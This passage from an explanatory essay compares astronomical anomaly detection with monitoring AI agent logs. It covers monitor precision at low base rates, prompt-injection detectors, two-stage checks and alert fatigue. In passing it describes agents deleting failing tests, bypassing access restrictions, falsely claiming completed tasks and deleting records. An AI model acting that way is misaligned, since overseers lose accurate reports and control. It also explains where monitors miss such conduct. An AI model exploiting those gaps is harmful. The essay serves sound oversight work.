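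Other contaminants come from the telescope itself. *Dataset of artefacts for machine learning applications in astronomy* (Sreejith, Pruzhinskaya and colleagues, 2025) presents 1,127 artefacts collected from ZTF data as training examples for software. The researchers steered their search towards artefacts, so the total doesn't measure how common artefacts are. But every object had at least 100 observations and had passed ZTF's quality check, so the dataset does show which kinds get through. The most common cause was light reflecting inside the telescope (391 cases), followed by faulty columns of pixels (234). Satellites and aircraft accounted for 103 cases and cosmic rays for only four, probably because a cosmic ray rarely hits the same spot twice. Sreejith and colleagues also cite an earlier anomaly search of ZTF data in which 68% of the outliers were artefacts.

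### Real–bogus classifiers

Astronomers screen out artefacts with programs called real–bogus classifiers. They train these classifiers on a few thousand detections labelled by eye, usually with the small image cutouts in each alert as input. *A Broker Integrated Algorithm for Gravitational Wave* (2026) describes ALeRCE's image classifier, a neural network designed to give the same answer however the cutout is rotated, which suits sky images because objects such as supernovae have no natural upright orientation.

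ZTF gives each detection a real–bogus score from 0 to 1, and each broker can choose its own threshold. Fink treats an alert as valid if it scores at least 0.55 and there are no bad pixels in the surrounding five-by-five square. A higher threshold would remove more artefacts but also more real objects. ALeRCE's image classifier recognises 87% of supernovae, according to a figure cited by Aleo and colleagues. It puts the other 13% in its four other classes, only one of which is "bogus". The 87% doesn't measure how many artefacts get through.

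These classifiers evaluate one detection at a time, which limits the errors they can detect. For example, a star that has moved since the template image was taken is a real star in every new image, so a single cutout may not reveal the problem that its detection history shows.

### The microwave ovens at Parkes

Some artefacts look so much like real events that they take years to explain. From 1998 onwards, the Parkes radio telescope in Australia picked up dozens of brief signals that astronomers later named perytons. Each one swept from high to low frequency, as pulses from deep space do because thin gas between the stars delays low radio frequencies more than high ones. The delay was also close to that of the first known fast radio burst, a millisecond flash reported in 2007, so some astronomers began to doubt that the burst had come from space.

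Perytons seemed to come from somewhere nearby. They appeared in all 13 of the receiver's beams at once, although the beams point at different patches of sky, and mostly during office hours on weekdays. But nobody knew what was producing them.

*Identifying the source of perytons at the Parkes radio telescope* (Petroff, Keane and colleagues, 2015) describes how the team found the source. In December 2014 the observatory installed a monitor that recorded radio interference over a much wider range of frequencies than the telescope was observing. The telescope detected three perytons in one week the following January, and each time the monitor also picked up a signal at 2.3 to 2.5 gigahertz, a range used by microwave ovens and wireless internet. A telescope in India, pointed at the same part of the sky during the third peryton, detected nothing.

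The team then tried to make a peryton. In February they ran the site's ovens with a mug of water inside and detected one, but somebody had been using the staff kitchen's oven at the same time. A second test, in March, produced none. On 17 March they stopped the ovens by opening the door before the time was up, and the staff kitchen's oven produced three perytons exactly when the door opened. Opening the door produced a peryton only about half the time, and the telescope had to be pointing so that the oven had a clear line to the receiver. An oven in the visitors' centre explained a second group of perytons with shorter delays.

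Knowing the cause also let Petroff and colleagues show that the ovens on site had not produced the first fast radio burst. They could not fully explain 16 of the 46 known Parkes perytons, which had arrived within seven minutes in June 1998, many of them 22 seconds apart. That spacing matches the cycle of an oven on reduced power, but the team could not reproduce perytons this way.

### Likely counterparts in AI logs

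Several of these problems probably have counterparts in the logs of AI agents. The comparisons below are inferences from how agents work, and nobody has measured these counterparts as astronomers have measured the problems in their surveys.

A broken tool would affect monitoring much as a faulty column of pixels affects a survey. If a search tool starts returning empty pages, agents may repeat the same query dozens of times or invent an answer, and an anomaly detector would rank those sessions high. The cause might not be clear from one session, but comparing many would reveal it if all the strange ones used the same tool and began within the same hour.

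Prompt changes are more like the perytons, because both tend to occur during staff working hours. When a developer edits an agent's standing instructions, every later session may differ slightly from the earlier ones. The developer could compare the times of the flags with a record of its prompt changes, much as the astronomers at Parkes used their interference monitor. It could also rerun a suspicious session with the old instructions. One rerun would not show whether the edit caused the flag, since a model can respond differently each time, just as the ovens did not always produce a peryton.

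A baseline can also become outdated. As people start using agents for new tasks, sessions that were unusual a year ago become routine. Fink has retrained its model several times, partly because ZTF's observing schedule and the seasons change what a normal night looks like. A problem that was already present when the developer measured normal behaviour would be worse. If agents were often deleting failing tests at that time, later deletions would look ordinary, and once the developer had fixed the problem, an agent that honestly reported a failed test might look unusual. The developer would then need to examine the baseline as well as the flagged session, as Fink's astronomers did with their flat light curves.

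Fink's rule against asteroids would be risky for monitoring AI systems. A developer could ignore any odd behaviour until it had appeared in four sessions, which would remove many one-off glitches, but the developer would also miss an agent that did something seriously harmful once.

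## Can expert feedback teach a detector which anomalies are interesting?

Rules such as Fink's minimum of four measurements each remove one kind of contaminant, and someone has to write every rule by hand. The rules also don't account for what each astronomer finds interesting, so one who studies exploding stars and one who studies pulsating stars receive the same nightly list. Active anomaly detection is meant to solve both problems. The program shows an expert the highest-ranked object, the expert judges whether it is interesting, and the program uses that judgment to re-rank the remaining objects. This repeats until the expert reaches the review limit.

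### Active Anomaly Discovery

Das, Wong and colleagues (2017), in *Incorporating Feedback into Tree-based Anomaly Detection*, built a detector that learns from expert feedback. It is based on the Isolation Forest, which scores each object by how few random cuts it takes to separate it from the rest. The cuts in each tree divide the data into small regions called leaves, and every object falls into one leaf per tree. Their method, Active Anomaly Discovery, keeps the trees fixed and uses the feedback to change how much each leaf counts towards the score.

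Kornilov, Korolev and colleagues (2024), in *Coniferest*, describe a version for astronomers. They belong to SNAD, an international team that searches for anomalies in survey data. With the sign reversed so that higher scores mean more unusual objects, their default score is

score(x) = w₁/d₁ + w₂/d₂ + … + w_K/d_K

Here K is the number of trees, d is the number of cuts to the object's leaf in each tree, and w is that leaf's weight. The algorithm works as follows:

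1. Build an Isolation Forest and give every leaf the same weight.
2. Show the expert the highest-scoring object that has no label yet.
3. Record the expert's label, "anomaly" or "nominal" (ordinary).
4. Calculate new weights.
5. Rescore all the objects and return to step 2.

In step 4, the program looks for weights that put the labelled anomalies in the top 3% of scores and keep the labelled ordinary objects out of it. If q is the score at the edge of the top 3%, the program minimises the sum of three terms:

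- the average amount by which labelled anomalies fall short of q
- the average amount by which labelled ordinary objects exceed q
- half the squared distance between the new weights and the old ones

The third term stops a handful of labels from overturning the whole ranking.

A small example shows how one label affects objects the expert has never seen. Suppose there are three trees and all weights start at 1. A faulty light curve lands in leaves two, two and four cuts deep, so it scores 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 1.25. Another faulty light curve shares the first two leaves but lies five cuts deep in the third tree, so it scores 1.2. A supernova in three other leaves scores 1.0. The expert rejects the first faulty curve. If the program then halves the weights of that curve's three leaves, its score falls to 0.625 and the other faulty curve's score falls to 0.7, which leaves the supernova at the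 top. But any supernova that shared those leaves would have dropped too.

Das and colleagues tested their version on eight data sets from outside astronomy, including medical and network-security data. It never did worse than the plain forest and sometimes found twice as many anomalies. A program stood in for the analyst in these tests and always gave the correct label, but human experts can make mistakes.

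Ishida, Kornilov and colleagues were the first to try the method on astronomical data, in *Active Anomaly Detection for time-domain discoveries* (2019). In 7,223 simulated light curves, they counted three kinds of object as anomalies: 184 pair-instability supernovae (predicted explosions of very massive stars), 47 unusually dim Type Ia supernovae, and 45 binary microlensing events, in which the gravitational lens is a pair of stars. Among 145 candidates, the plain forest found 11 anomalies and the feedback method found 117.

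However, 112 of those 117 were pair-instability supernovae, the most common of the three kinds. The number of microlensing events found fell from seven to five, and neither method found any of the dim supernovae. When the researchers counted only microlensing events as anomalies, the feedback method found 11. So the labels steered the search, but when "anomaly" was defined broadly, they steered it mostly towards the kind that was easiest to find.

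The results were similar for 1,999 real light curves from a supernova catalogue. Two supernova specialists examined 40 candidates from each method and found six anomalies among the plain forest's candidates and 11 among the feedback method's. Only one anomaly was on both lists. The feedback method missed the plain forest's other five, including three superluminous supernovae, which are at least ten times brighter than ordinary ones. Five of the feedback method's 11 were dim Type Ia supernovae, and another looked odd only because the catalogue contained wrong measurements. Using feedback alone would have found more anomalies but missed some of the most interesting ones.

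### PineForest

SNAD's other algorithm, PineForest, changes the trees instead of the weights. It also starts with an Isolation Forest and shows the expert the top-ranked object. After each label, it grows more random trees, scores all the trees against the labels so far, and drops the lowest-scoring ones. A tree's score is the total depth of the labelled ordinary objects minus the total depth of the labelled anomalies. If a tree isolates a known supernova after three cuts and a known artefact after eight, it scores 8 − 3 = 5. A tree that takes seven cuts for the supernova and four for the artefact scores 4 − 7 = −3 and will probably be dropped. Over time, more of the forest consists of trees that separate what the expert wants from what the expert has rejected.

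PineForest scores each tree using only addition and subtraction, whereas Active Anomaly Discovery adjusts a separate weight for every leaf in the forest. If an astronomer already has a few confirmed objects of the right kind, PineForest can also use them to drop unsuitable trees before the expert examines anything.

SNAD has used both algorithms to search for particular kinds of object. In *Supernova search with active learning in ZTF DR3* (2022), an expert examined 30 objects in each field of sky and rejected everything that did not look like a supernova. According to *SNAD* (Pruzhinskaya, Ishida and colleagues, 2026), the search covered 70 fields, and 104 of the 2,100 objects examined were supernova-like, 57 of them new. In a later search of about 14 million objects, PineForest started from eight confirmed superluminous supernovae. The team examined 120 candidates and found eight likely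 superluminous supernovae, two of them previously unreported.

Kornilov and colleagues rightly point out that nobody would find 100 supernovae in a random sample of 2,000 objects, but this doesn't show how much of the success came from the feedback. Measuring that would require searching the same fields with a forest that gets no feedback or with a supernova classifier.

### Astronomaly and Protege

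Lochner and Bassett described an early personalised system in *Astronomaly* (2020). Its users rate how interesting objects are from 0 to 5 instead of choosing between two labels. A separate model learns to predict these scores for the remaining objects, and the system adjusts each prediction according to how similar the object is to ones the user has already scored. This lets it keep exploring parts of the data that the user has barely seen. Astronomaly's best-known find is a ring-shaped radio source named SAURON, whose physics astronomers still don't understand, according to *Enabling New Discoveries with Machine Learning* (2026).

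A successor, Protege, learns directly from the user's ratings, without the initial anomaly scores. It selects objects with high predicted interest and some whose predictions are very uncertain.

*Comparing Active Anomaly Detection Frameworks* (Sreejith and Nichol, 2026) compares Astronomaly, Protege and PineForest on the same data, with 100 labels for each framework. One task was to find variable stars among 430,431 ZTF light curves. The other was to find merging or disturbed galaxies among 283,354 images from the Euclid space telescope.

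| System | Variable stars found in 100 | Merging or disturbed galaxies found in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Protege | 83 | 19 |
| PineForest | 78 | 70 |
| Astronomaly | 38 | 29 |

Protege ranked first on light curves but last on images, so a team that chose a system from the light-curve test alone would have chosen badly for images. Of Astronomaly's 100 light curves, 54 were artefacts, as were 97 of the next 100 it recommended. The dozens of rejections it had received by then had not steered it away from faulty data.

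Another experiment measured learning more directly. Sreejith and Nichol supplied 15 known RR Lyrae stars and then labelled 100 more objects with each system. In a test group of 50 other RR Lyrae stars, the share that ranked in the system's top 100 rose from 4% to 96% with Protege, from 58% to 98% with PineForest, and from 4% to 6% with Astronomaly. PineForest started high because it implements the Isolation Forest differently, so its final lead over Astronomaly is not entirely due to better use of feedback.

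Labels from an earlier session did not always help either. When Sreejith and Nichol restarted PineForest with the labels from the first round of the galaxy test, it found between 54 and 62 galaxies in the next 100 images, compared with 70 the first time. The first round may have caused part of the drop by using up some of the easiest examples.

### A supernova classifier does as well

In *Supernova scores for active anomaly detection*, Semenikhin, Kornilov and colleagues (2026) ran the comparison missing from the earlier supernova search. They took ten fields with nearly four million objects in total, described each object by 47 features and examined 30 candidates per field with each method. They also trained an ordinary classifier on 674 confirmed supernovae and 16,300 other objects, and removed those supernovae from the fields before searching. The classifier gives each object a supernova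 score, which they could give PineForest as a 48th feature.

| Method | Supernovae found among 300 candidates |
|---|---|
| PineForest | 7 |
| PineForest with labelled examples | 14 |
| PineForest with the supernova score | 4 |
| PineForest with both | 45 |
| Ranking by the supernova score alone | 44 |

The supernova score did not help PineForest on its own. An Isolation Forest chooses features at random, so a very informative feature gets no more cuts than any of the other 47. Labelled examples let PineForest keep the trees that use the score well. Using the examples along with the score raised the total from 4 to 45, far more than chance could explain.

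But sorting the objects by the classifier's score found 44, without a forest or expert feedback. The two methods also did well or badly in mostly the same fields. For a target such as supernovae, which astronomers can already describe with hundreds of examples, active anomaly detection had no measurable advantage over a classifier.

Semenikhin and colleagues say they used supernovae only to show that the method can focus on a chosen part of the data. They acknowledge that the result may seem to reduce the role of active anomaly detection in finding supernovae, but say that existing systems already find supernovae efficiently in the alert stream. They want to apply the method to much rarer events, such as gravitational lenses, while keeping its ability to find objects nobody expected.

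This argument has some merit, since few rare kinds of object have 674 confirmed examples, and the search for superluminous supernovae began with only eight. But without a classifier's score, labelled examples raised PineForest's yield only from 7 to 14, and a difference that large would arise by chance about 9% of the time if the examples had no effect. Rare targets often have no good classifier, so this weaker result may better indicate how the method would perform on them.

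The experiment is also weak evidence about unforeseen objects, because its tables count only supernovae. Semenikhin and colleagues did find a strange helium-rich star in our galaxy, with an outburst that lasted more than a year and fits neither of the usual explanations. They found it while developing the classifier and running the PineForest searches, but they don't report which method picked it out.

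Pruzhinskaya's *What ZTF Saw Where Rubin Looked* describes a more open-ended PineForest search. SNAD members examined 400 candidates from four fields and found six uncatalogued variable stars, all of known types.

### When the experts disagree

Each of these searches had one expert or a small team with an agreed target. Fink has tried to learn from a larger and more varied group. Its public Telegram bot shows people unusual alerts, and they react with a thumbs up for "anomalous" or a thumbs down for "nominal". By 27 January 2026, 31 volunteers had given 1,533 reactions. Pruzhinskaya and colleagues used these reactions to retrain Fink's forests with Active Anomaly Discovery.

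Eclipsing binaries, pairs of stars that regularly pass in front of each other, were the only class that had enough reactions and that all the volunteers consistently marked as nominal. After retraining, most of the eclipsing binaries dropped out of the top ranks. However, the researchers checked this on the same alerts that the volunteers had marked. The algorithm is designed to lower the scores of objects labelled nominal, so the result shows that it worked as intended, but not how well it would recognise new eclipsing binaries.

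Most other classes received mixed reactions. Dwarf novae, stars that flare repeatedly as they draw gas from a companion, were the largest class among both the objects marked anomalous and those marked nominal. Both reactions are reasonable, because astronomers already know thousands of dwarf novae, but someone who studies them wants to see each new one.

The algorithm has trouble with such disagreements. Two dwarf novae with similar light curves share many leaves, so a thumbs up for one tends to raise the same weights that a thumbs down for the other lowers. The resulting ranking may suit neither expert. Pruzhinskaya and colleagues plan to build a separate model for each expert's interests instead.

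Expertise also affects what people notice. The SNAD overview by Pruzhinskaya and colleagues gives the example of a supernova specialist who overlooks something odd in the light curve of a Cepheid (a type of pulsating star) that a Cepheid specialist would spot immediately. The supernova specialist would wrongly label the object "nominal", and the algorithm would treat that label like any other.

The same expert can also label an object differently on a second look. Sreejith inspected 10,000 Euclid images and picked out 799 unusual objects, which both researchers then examined more closely. They kept seven of 12 suspected collisional ring galaxies, which form when one galaxy passes through another. They rejected ten of 35 possible gravitational lenses, and five of those ten were ring galaxies. Four objects first labelled as ring galaxies became lens candidates.

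### Reviewers of AI logs

A developer could use the same methods to rank AI trajectories. Reviewers would mark each flagged session as worth investigating or not, and the detector would learn from their decisions. How well this would work has to be inferred from the astronomers' experience, but similar disagreements seem likely.

Suppose an agent can't open a file it needs, finds a copy in another folder and finishes the task. A security specialist may want to investigate, because the agent got around an access restriction. An engineer who knows that everyone on the project is allowed to read the file may see only good problem-solving. If one model is trained on both reviewers' labels, the labels may partly cancel out, as the reactions to dwarf novae probably did. Before retraining the detector, the developer could have two reviewers label each session in a sample and check how often they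 disagree. It could also train separate detectors for separate concerns, such as security and dishonest reporting.

A more serious problem can arise when the reviewers agree. Suppose they correctly reject 20 flagged sessions in a row because the agent deleted only temporary files. The detector would learn to rank sessions with many deletions lower. If an agent later deleted the only copy of a customer's records, that session might share most of its features with the harmless ones and also rank low. Reviewers would probably never see it, so they couldn't correct the detector.

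More labels can't fix this if the features don't distinguish the two cases. The developer would have to add a feature that does, such as whether another copy of the file existed.

Reviewers could also examine some sessions that the feedback has pushed down the ranking. They might take 80 sessions from the trained detector's list and 20 from the original forest's. In Ishida and colleagues' test on real light curves, the original forest's list contained three superluminous supernovae that the feedback method had missed. However, reviewers would spend some of their time on harmless oddities that they had already taught the detector to ignore.

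## What does a low base rate do to a good detector?

Suppose an AI developer logs 10 million agent sessions, 10 of which contain something harmful. Its monitor flags 90% of harmful sessions and one in a thousand ordinary ones, which would be an excellent result in most published tests. On these logs, the monitor flags nine harmful sessions and about 10,000 ordinary ones, so reviewers have to read more than 1,100 sessions for each harmful one they find.

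### The formula for precision

Let N be the number of sessions, π the base rate, r the recall and f the false positive rate. There are πN harmful sessions, and the monitor flags πrN of them. It also flags (1 − π)fN of the ordinary ones. Dividing the true alerts by all the alerts gives the precision, and N cancels out:

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

Here π is 0.000001, r is 0.9 and f is 0.001, which gives a precision of 0.09%.

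The monitor still provides a lot of information. Before it runs, the odds that a given session is harmful are about one to a million. A flag multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio, r/f, which is 900 here. This raises them to only nine to 10,000 because they started so low.

Better recall would barely improve precision, which would be 0.1% even if the monitor caught all ten harmful sessions. If it caught nine, it could raise only nine false alerts for half of its alerts to be true. That would require f to fall to about nine in 10 million, about 1/1,100 of its current value.

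People often judge a test result by the test's accuracy and forget how rare the condition is, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) gives the example of a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

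Axelsson then applied the formula to a small computer network with a million log records a day and two break-ins, each affecting about ten records. Even if a detector caught every break-in, a false positive rate of one in 100,000 would make a third of its alarms false. At a rate of one in 1,000, about 98% would be false. Published false positive rates for anomaly detectors, all from one study of simple statistical methods, were at least ten times Axelsson's target of one in 100,000. Some detectors of known attacks came close to the target, but they caught a much smaller share of new attacks.

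### Noise in a telescope image

The astronomers' five-sigma threshold has a false positive rate of about 2.9 in 10 million. That is lower than our monitor needs, but some noise still exceeds the threshold. The earlier figure of 900 false detections per Rubin exposure is too high because it treats every pixel as independent. The atmosphere typically blurs a star to about four pixels wide, so the image contains nearly 180 million star-sized patches. One measurement per patch would produce about 50 false detections, but the software looks for peaks at every pixel, so the real number is higher.

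Jones, Slater and colleagues (2017), in *The Large Synoptic Survey Telescope as a Near-Earth Object Discovery Machine*, used a formula that takes this into account:

number of noise peaks = A × ν × e^(−ν²/2) / (2^(5/2) × π^(3/2) × σ²)

A is the number of pixels, ν is the threshold in standard deviations, and σ is the width of the blur in pixels. The formula gives 59 false detections per square degree, or about 570 per exposure. *Projected Near-Earth Object Discovery Performance of the Large Synoptic Survey Telescope* (2017) assumes slightly sharper images and gets 650.

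The exponential term makes the number of false detections very sensitive to the threshold. Raising the threshold from 5 to 5.5 sigma cuts the number by a factor of 12, and lowering it to 4.5 multiplies the number by almost ten. Software that underestimates the noise by 10% has the same effect as lowering the threshold to 4.5.

Astronomers can therefore choose a threshold based on how many chances there are for a false detection. *Digital Tracking Observations Can Discover Asteroids Ten Times Fainter than Conventional Searches* (2015) describes a search that tested about 620 billion combinations of position and motion. The expected number of false detections was 600 at six sigma, 0.8 at seven and 0.0004 at eight, so the team chose seven. An AI developer has no such formula for the scores of ordinary sessions and would have to measure how often those scores cross each threshold.

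### What ROC AUC leaves out

Researchers often summarise a detector's performance with the ROC AUC, the area under its receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The curve plots recall against the false positive rate for every possible threshold. Lowering the threshold increases both. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful session scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

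The base rate doesn't affect the area under the ROC curve (AUC). The AUC also covers false positive rates from 0 to 100%, although a developer with millions of sessions can only use rates very close to zero. Suppose our monitor's ROC curve consists of two straight lines, one from the origin to the point where the false positive rate is 0.001 and recall is 0.9, and one from there to the top right corner. Its AUC is 0.9495. A second monitor that reaches the same recall with a false positive rate of nine in 10 million has an AUC of 0.9500. Both round to 0.95, but at a base rate of one in a million, the first monitor's precision is 0.09% and the second's is 50%.

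### AI monitors at lower base rates

Most tests of AI monitors contain far more bad behaviour than a developer would expect in its logs. In *AutoMonitor-Bench*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 22 language models as monitors on equal numbers of good and bad examples. They also trained a small model to recognise insecure code. It caught essentially all the insecure code in the test and wrongly flagged 3% of the good examples, so its precision, the share of flagged examples that were insecure, was 97%. If one program in 10,000 were insecure, the same error rates would give a precision of 0.3%.

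*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) examines eleven evaluations. Attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test examples, and none of the evaluations varied that share. The paper then calculates how precise several detectors would be if 2% of sessions were attacks, in which an agent follows instructions that someone planted in a web page or file it reads. AgentDrift contains synthetic trajectories, while AgentDojo contains recorded runs of real models. AlignmentCheck is a published prompt that asks a language model whether each of the agent's actions serves the user's request.

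| Detector | Test data | ROC AUC | Recall | False positive rate | Precision at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on tool use and behaviour | AgentDrift | 0.879 | 77% | 19% | 7.6% |
| Neural network reading the order of tool calls | AgentDrift | 0.936 | 68% | 4.5% | 24% |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 | AgentDrift | 0.856 | 85% | 22% | 7.3% |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 | AgentDojo | 0.930 | 90% | 17% | 9.6% |
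| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | AgentDrift | 0.817 | 87% | 31% | 5.4% |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | AgentDojo | 0.934 | 88% | 3.8% | 32% |

On AgentDojo, the two versions of AlignmentCheck have almost the same AUC, but one is more than three times as precise as the other. The 32% figure has a wide 95% interval, from 20% to 59%, because there were only 392 ordinary runs.

Precision also depends on what the ordinary sessions are like. The logistic regression's precision would be 12% if they were all routine, but 4% if they all resembled attacks. A classifier that used only the words in each trajectory had a nearly perfect AUC of 0.999 on AgentDrift, because it had learned quirks of the program that generated the data, but it did no better than chance on AgentDojo.

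Nobody knows the true rate of such attacks, and 2% is 20,000 times the one-in-a-million base rate in our example. At our example's rate, only about 23 of every million alerts from even the most precise detector in the table would be correct.

Searching for unknown kinds of behaviour makes the problem worse. In *Unknown Unknowns*, Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026) asked language models to spot manipulative answers, such as those with hidden advertising or invented expert credentials. When they told GPT-4.1 which kind of manipulation to look for, it caught 88% of the manipulative answers and wrongly flagged 10% of the others. With only a general description of manipulation, it caught 80% and wrongly flagged 19%. If 5% of answers were manipulative, precision would be 32% with the specific description and 18% with the general one. Given the general description, the newer GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged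 only 10% of the other answers, but it missed 27% of the manipulative ones, compared with 20% for GPT-4.1.

*PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests whether models can predict an agent's unethical action before it happens, and assumes a base rate of 8%. Its targets are a miss rate of at most 25% and a precision of at least 70%. To reach that precision, a monitor that missed exactly 25% of unethical cases could wrongly flag at most about 2.8% of ordinary ones. None of the models tested met both targets.

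False positive rates also depend on what the monitor counts as one item. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) describes a detector for agents that leak information, whose threshold flags 5% of harmless calls. If those flags occurred independently, about 69% of episodes would contain at least one. The actual share was 59% because flags tended to occur in the same episodes. A developer that stops an agent at its first flag would therefore interrupt most episodes, even though the rate per call seems low.

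### Adding a second stage

A developer can reduce false alerts by passing each flagged session to a second, more careful detector. Suppose this detector recognises 90% of harmful sessions and wrongly confirms 1% of ordinary ones. If its errors are independent of the monitor's, it keeps about eight of the nine true alerts and 100 of the 10,000 false ones. Precision rises from 0.09% to 7.5%, so reviewers read about 13 sessions for each harmful one they find.

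*Agentic Security* (2026) points out that this gain depends on the errors being independent. The table below shows what happens if the second detector automatically repeats the monitor's mistake on some false alerts and judges the rest independently.

| False alerts on which the second detector repeats the mistake | False alerts left | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 7.5% |
| 1% | 199 | 3.9% |
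| 10% | 1,090 | 0.7% |
| 50% | 5,050 | 0.2% |

An overlap of 1% nearly halves the precision. *Agentic Security* concludes that two prompts to the same model are "one detector with extra latency".

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports error rates for a two-stage check on the actions of its coding agent. Both stages use the same model and nearly the same prompt, but the first has to answer immediately and the second reasons before deciding. The first stage alone wrongly flagged 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. With the second stage added, the check wrongly flagged 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of dangerous ones. The second stage therefore removed about 95% of the false flags and about 11% of the correct ones. The miss rates are uncertain because they come from only 52 dangerous actions.

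Running the cheaper stage first can also save money. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a system whose cheap first detector has two thresholds. Only cases that score between them go to a more expensive model.

Taking another picture is an almost ideal second stage for filtering out random noise. The noise is new each time, so two noise peaks should land in the same star-sized patch only about once in 500 pairs of Rubin exposures. But a second picture doesn't help if the template is wrong, as it was for ZTF's long-faded supernovae.

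### A fixed threshold or a fixed number

A developer can review every session that scores above a threshold, or a fixed number of the highest-scoring sessions each day, as Fink does with its ten alerts a night.

With a fixed threshold, twice as many sessions produce twice as many false alerts to review. A change in the kind of traffic can have an even larger effect. When Abbasi and colleagues hid all the tool names in their test data, to imitate agents with unfamiliar tools, the logistic regression's false positive rate rose from 19% to 66%.

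Reviewing a fixed number of sessions keeps the workload steady, but the number doesn't change with how many sessions are harmful. If reviewers read 100 sessions a day, they find nothing in at least 90 of them on a day with ten harmful sessions, and they miss at least 200 on a day with 300. A developer could have reviewers read the 100 highest-scoring sessions every day and add more reviewers when an unusual number of sessions score above a threshold.

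Fixing the amount of human review also allows a fair comparison between detectors. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) makes this comparison for agents that say they have completed a task when they haven't. Simple classifiers based on word counts found four to eight times as many of these cases as the best language-model judge.

### When an alert is worth reading

Low precision is acceptable if reviews are cheap and misses are expensive. Let p be the probability that a flagged session is harmful, C the cost of reading it, and M the harm that reading it would prevent. The developer pays C every time and saves M with probability p, so the review is worthwhile if

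pM > C, or p > C/M

Suppose reviewing one alert costs $20. At a precision of 0.09%, reviewing all the monitor's alerts pays off only if each harmful session found saves more than about $22,000. After the second stage, that threshold falls to about $270.

The same rule applies to reading the sessions that the second stage rejected. These number about 9,900 and contain an average of 0.9 harmful sessions. Reading them all would cost about $198,000, so it makes sense only if a miss costs more than $220,000. That could be true of a stolen customer database but not of a deleted test.

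The developer should apply the rule to the last session on the list, not to the average, because sessions near the bottom are less likely to be harmful. The rule also requires p to be a probability. An anomaly score isn't a probability, so the developer would have to estimate p by checking how often sessions with similar scores turned out to be harmful.

The harm from a false alarm depends on what happens next. In Claude Code, a blocked action usually leads to one retry, because the agent looks for another way to do the task. Waking an engineer is much more disruptive. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that responding to every alarm is expensive, while ignoring alarms makes the detector useless.

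### Dividing a review budget

Reviewers who read only flagged sessions never see what the monitor misses. Suppose the developer can afford 500 reviews and divides them as follows:

| Group | Sessions | Harmful, on average | Reviews | Harmful found, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by both stages | 108 | 8.1 | 108 | 8.1 |
| Flagged by the monitor only | 9,901 | 0.9 | 192 | 0.02 |
| Never flagged | 9,989,991 | 1.0 | 200 | 0.00002 |

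Reviewers will make almost all of their finds in the first 108 reviews. They will probably find nothing in the 192 sessions that the second stage rejected, but harmful sessions are about 900 times more common among rejected sessions than among sessions the monitor never flagged. The rejected sessions are therefore the better place to look for rare events that narrowly escaped detection.

The 200 random reviews are meant to find common problems that the monitor doesn't detect at all. They have almost no chance of finding the one harmful session that it missed. If agents were deleting failing tests in 1% of sessions and the monitor didn't flag it, 200 random reviews would have an 87% chance of including at least one case. At 0.1% of sessions the chance would be 18%, and at one in 10,000 it would be 2%. The random reviews are also the only ones in the table that give a representative sample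 of ordinary sessions.

The best way to divide the review budget between flagged and random sessions depends on how much the developer trusts its monitor. A monitor that is new, or whose agents have just received new tools, is more likely to miss something common, which is a reason to review more sessions at random. Once reviewers have read every alert that passes the cost rule, moving more of the budget to flagged sessions gains little.

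### Alert fatigue

The calculations so far assume that reviewers recognise every harmful session they read. Axelsson doubted that they would when most alarms are false. He had no experiments on intrusion detection to cite, but studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and similar settings suggested that most people stop trusting an alarm well before half its warnings are false.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks with an agent that asked permission before certain commands. Once per session, the researchers replaced a permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

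Anthropic was making the case for its own product. The testers had less reason to be careful because they weren't working on their own projects, and they were also trying to finish another task, while a log reviewer's job is to look for problems. Attention may also depend on the format, since Claude Code's users reject 3% of permission requests but 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval.

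In the experiment, the automated check missed 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers caught only six of those, or 5%. They caught about 15% of the commands that the check blocked. Some dangerous commands seem to have been hard for both people and the software to catch, so a human reviewer is not a fully independent second stage.

If fatigue affects log reviewers in a similar way, they could find fewer harmful sessions when given a longer list of alerts. Five reviewers would have about 22 alerts each if they split the 108 that pass both stages, but about 2,000 each if they split the alerts from the monitor alone. If they noticed 17% of the harmful sessions on the short list and 5% on the long one, they would find on average 1.4 on the short list and 0.45 on the long one, even though the long list contains more of them.

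## How can false alarms and missed events be counted without an answer key?

The last section assumed that the monitor had a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of one in a thousand. A developer has to measure both rates on real logs, without a list of all the harmful sessions to check the flags against. Physicists searching for gravitational waves faced a harder version of this problem, because until 2015 they had never detected one and still had to work out how often noise alone would look like a discovery.

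### Shifting one detector's clock

Gravitational waves are ripples in space that very slightly stretch and squeeze distances. The LIGO observatory looks for them with two detectors, in Hanford, Washington, and Livingston, Louisiana. A wave takes at most 10 milliseconds to travel between the sites, so one of LIGO's main searches keeps only pairs of signals that arrive within 15 milliseconds of each other and match the same predicted waveform. The extra 5 milliseconds allow for timing errors.

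Noise sometimes produces such a pair by chance. Physicists can't calculate how often this happens from a formula, because the detectors pick up irregular bursts as well as steady random noise. They can't record noise by itself either, since nothing can shield a detector from gravitational waves.

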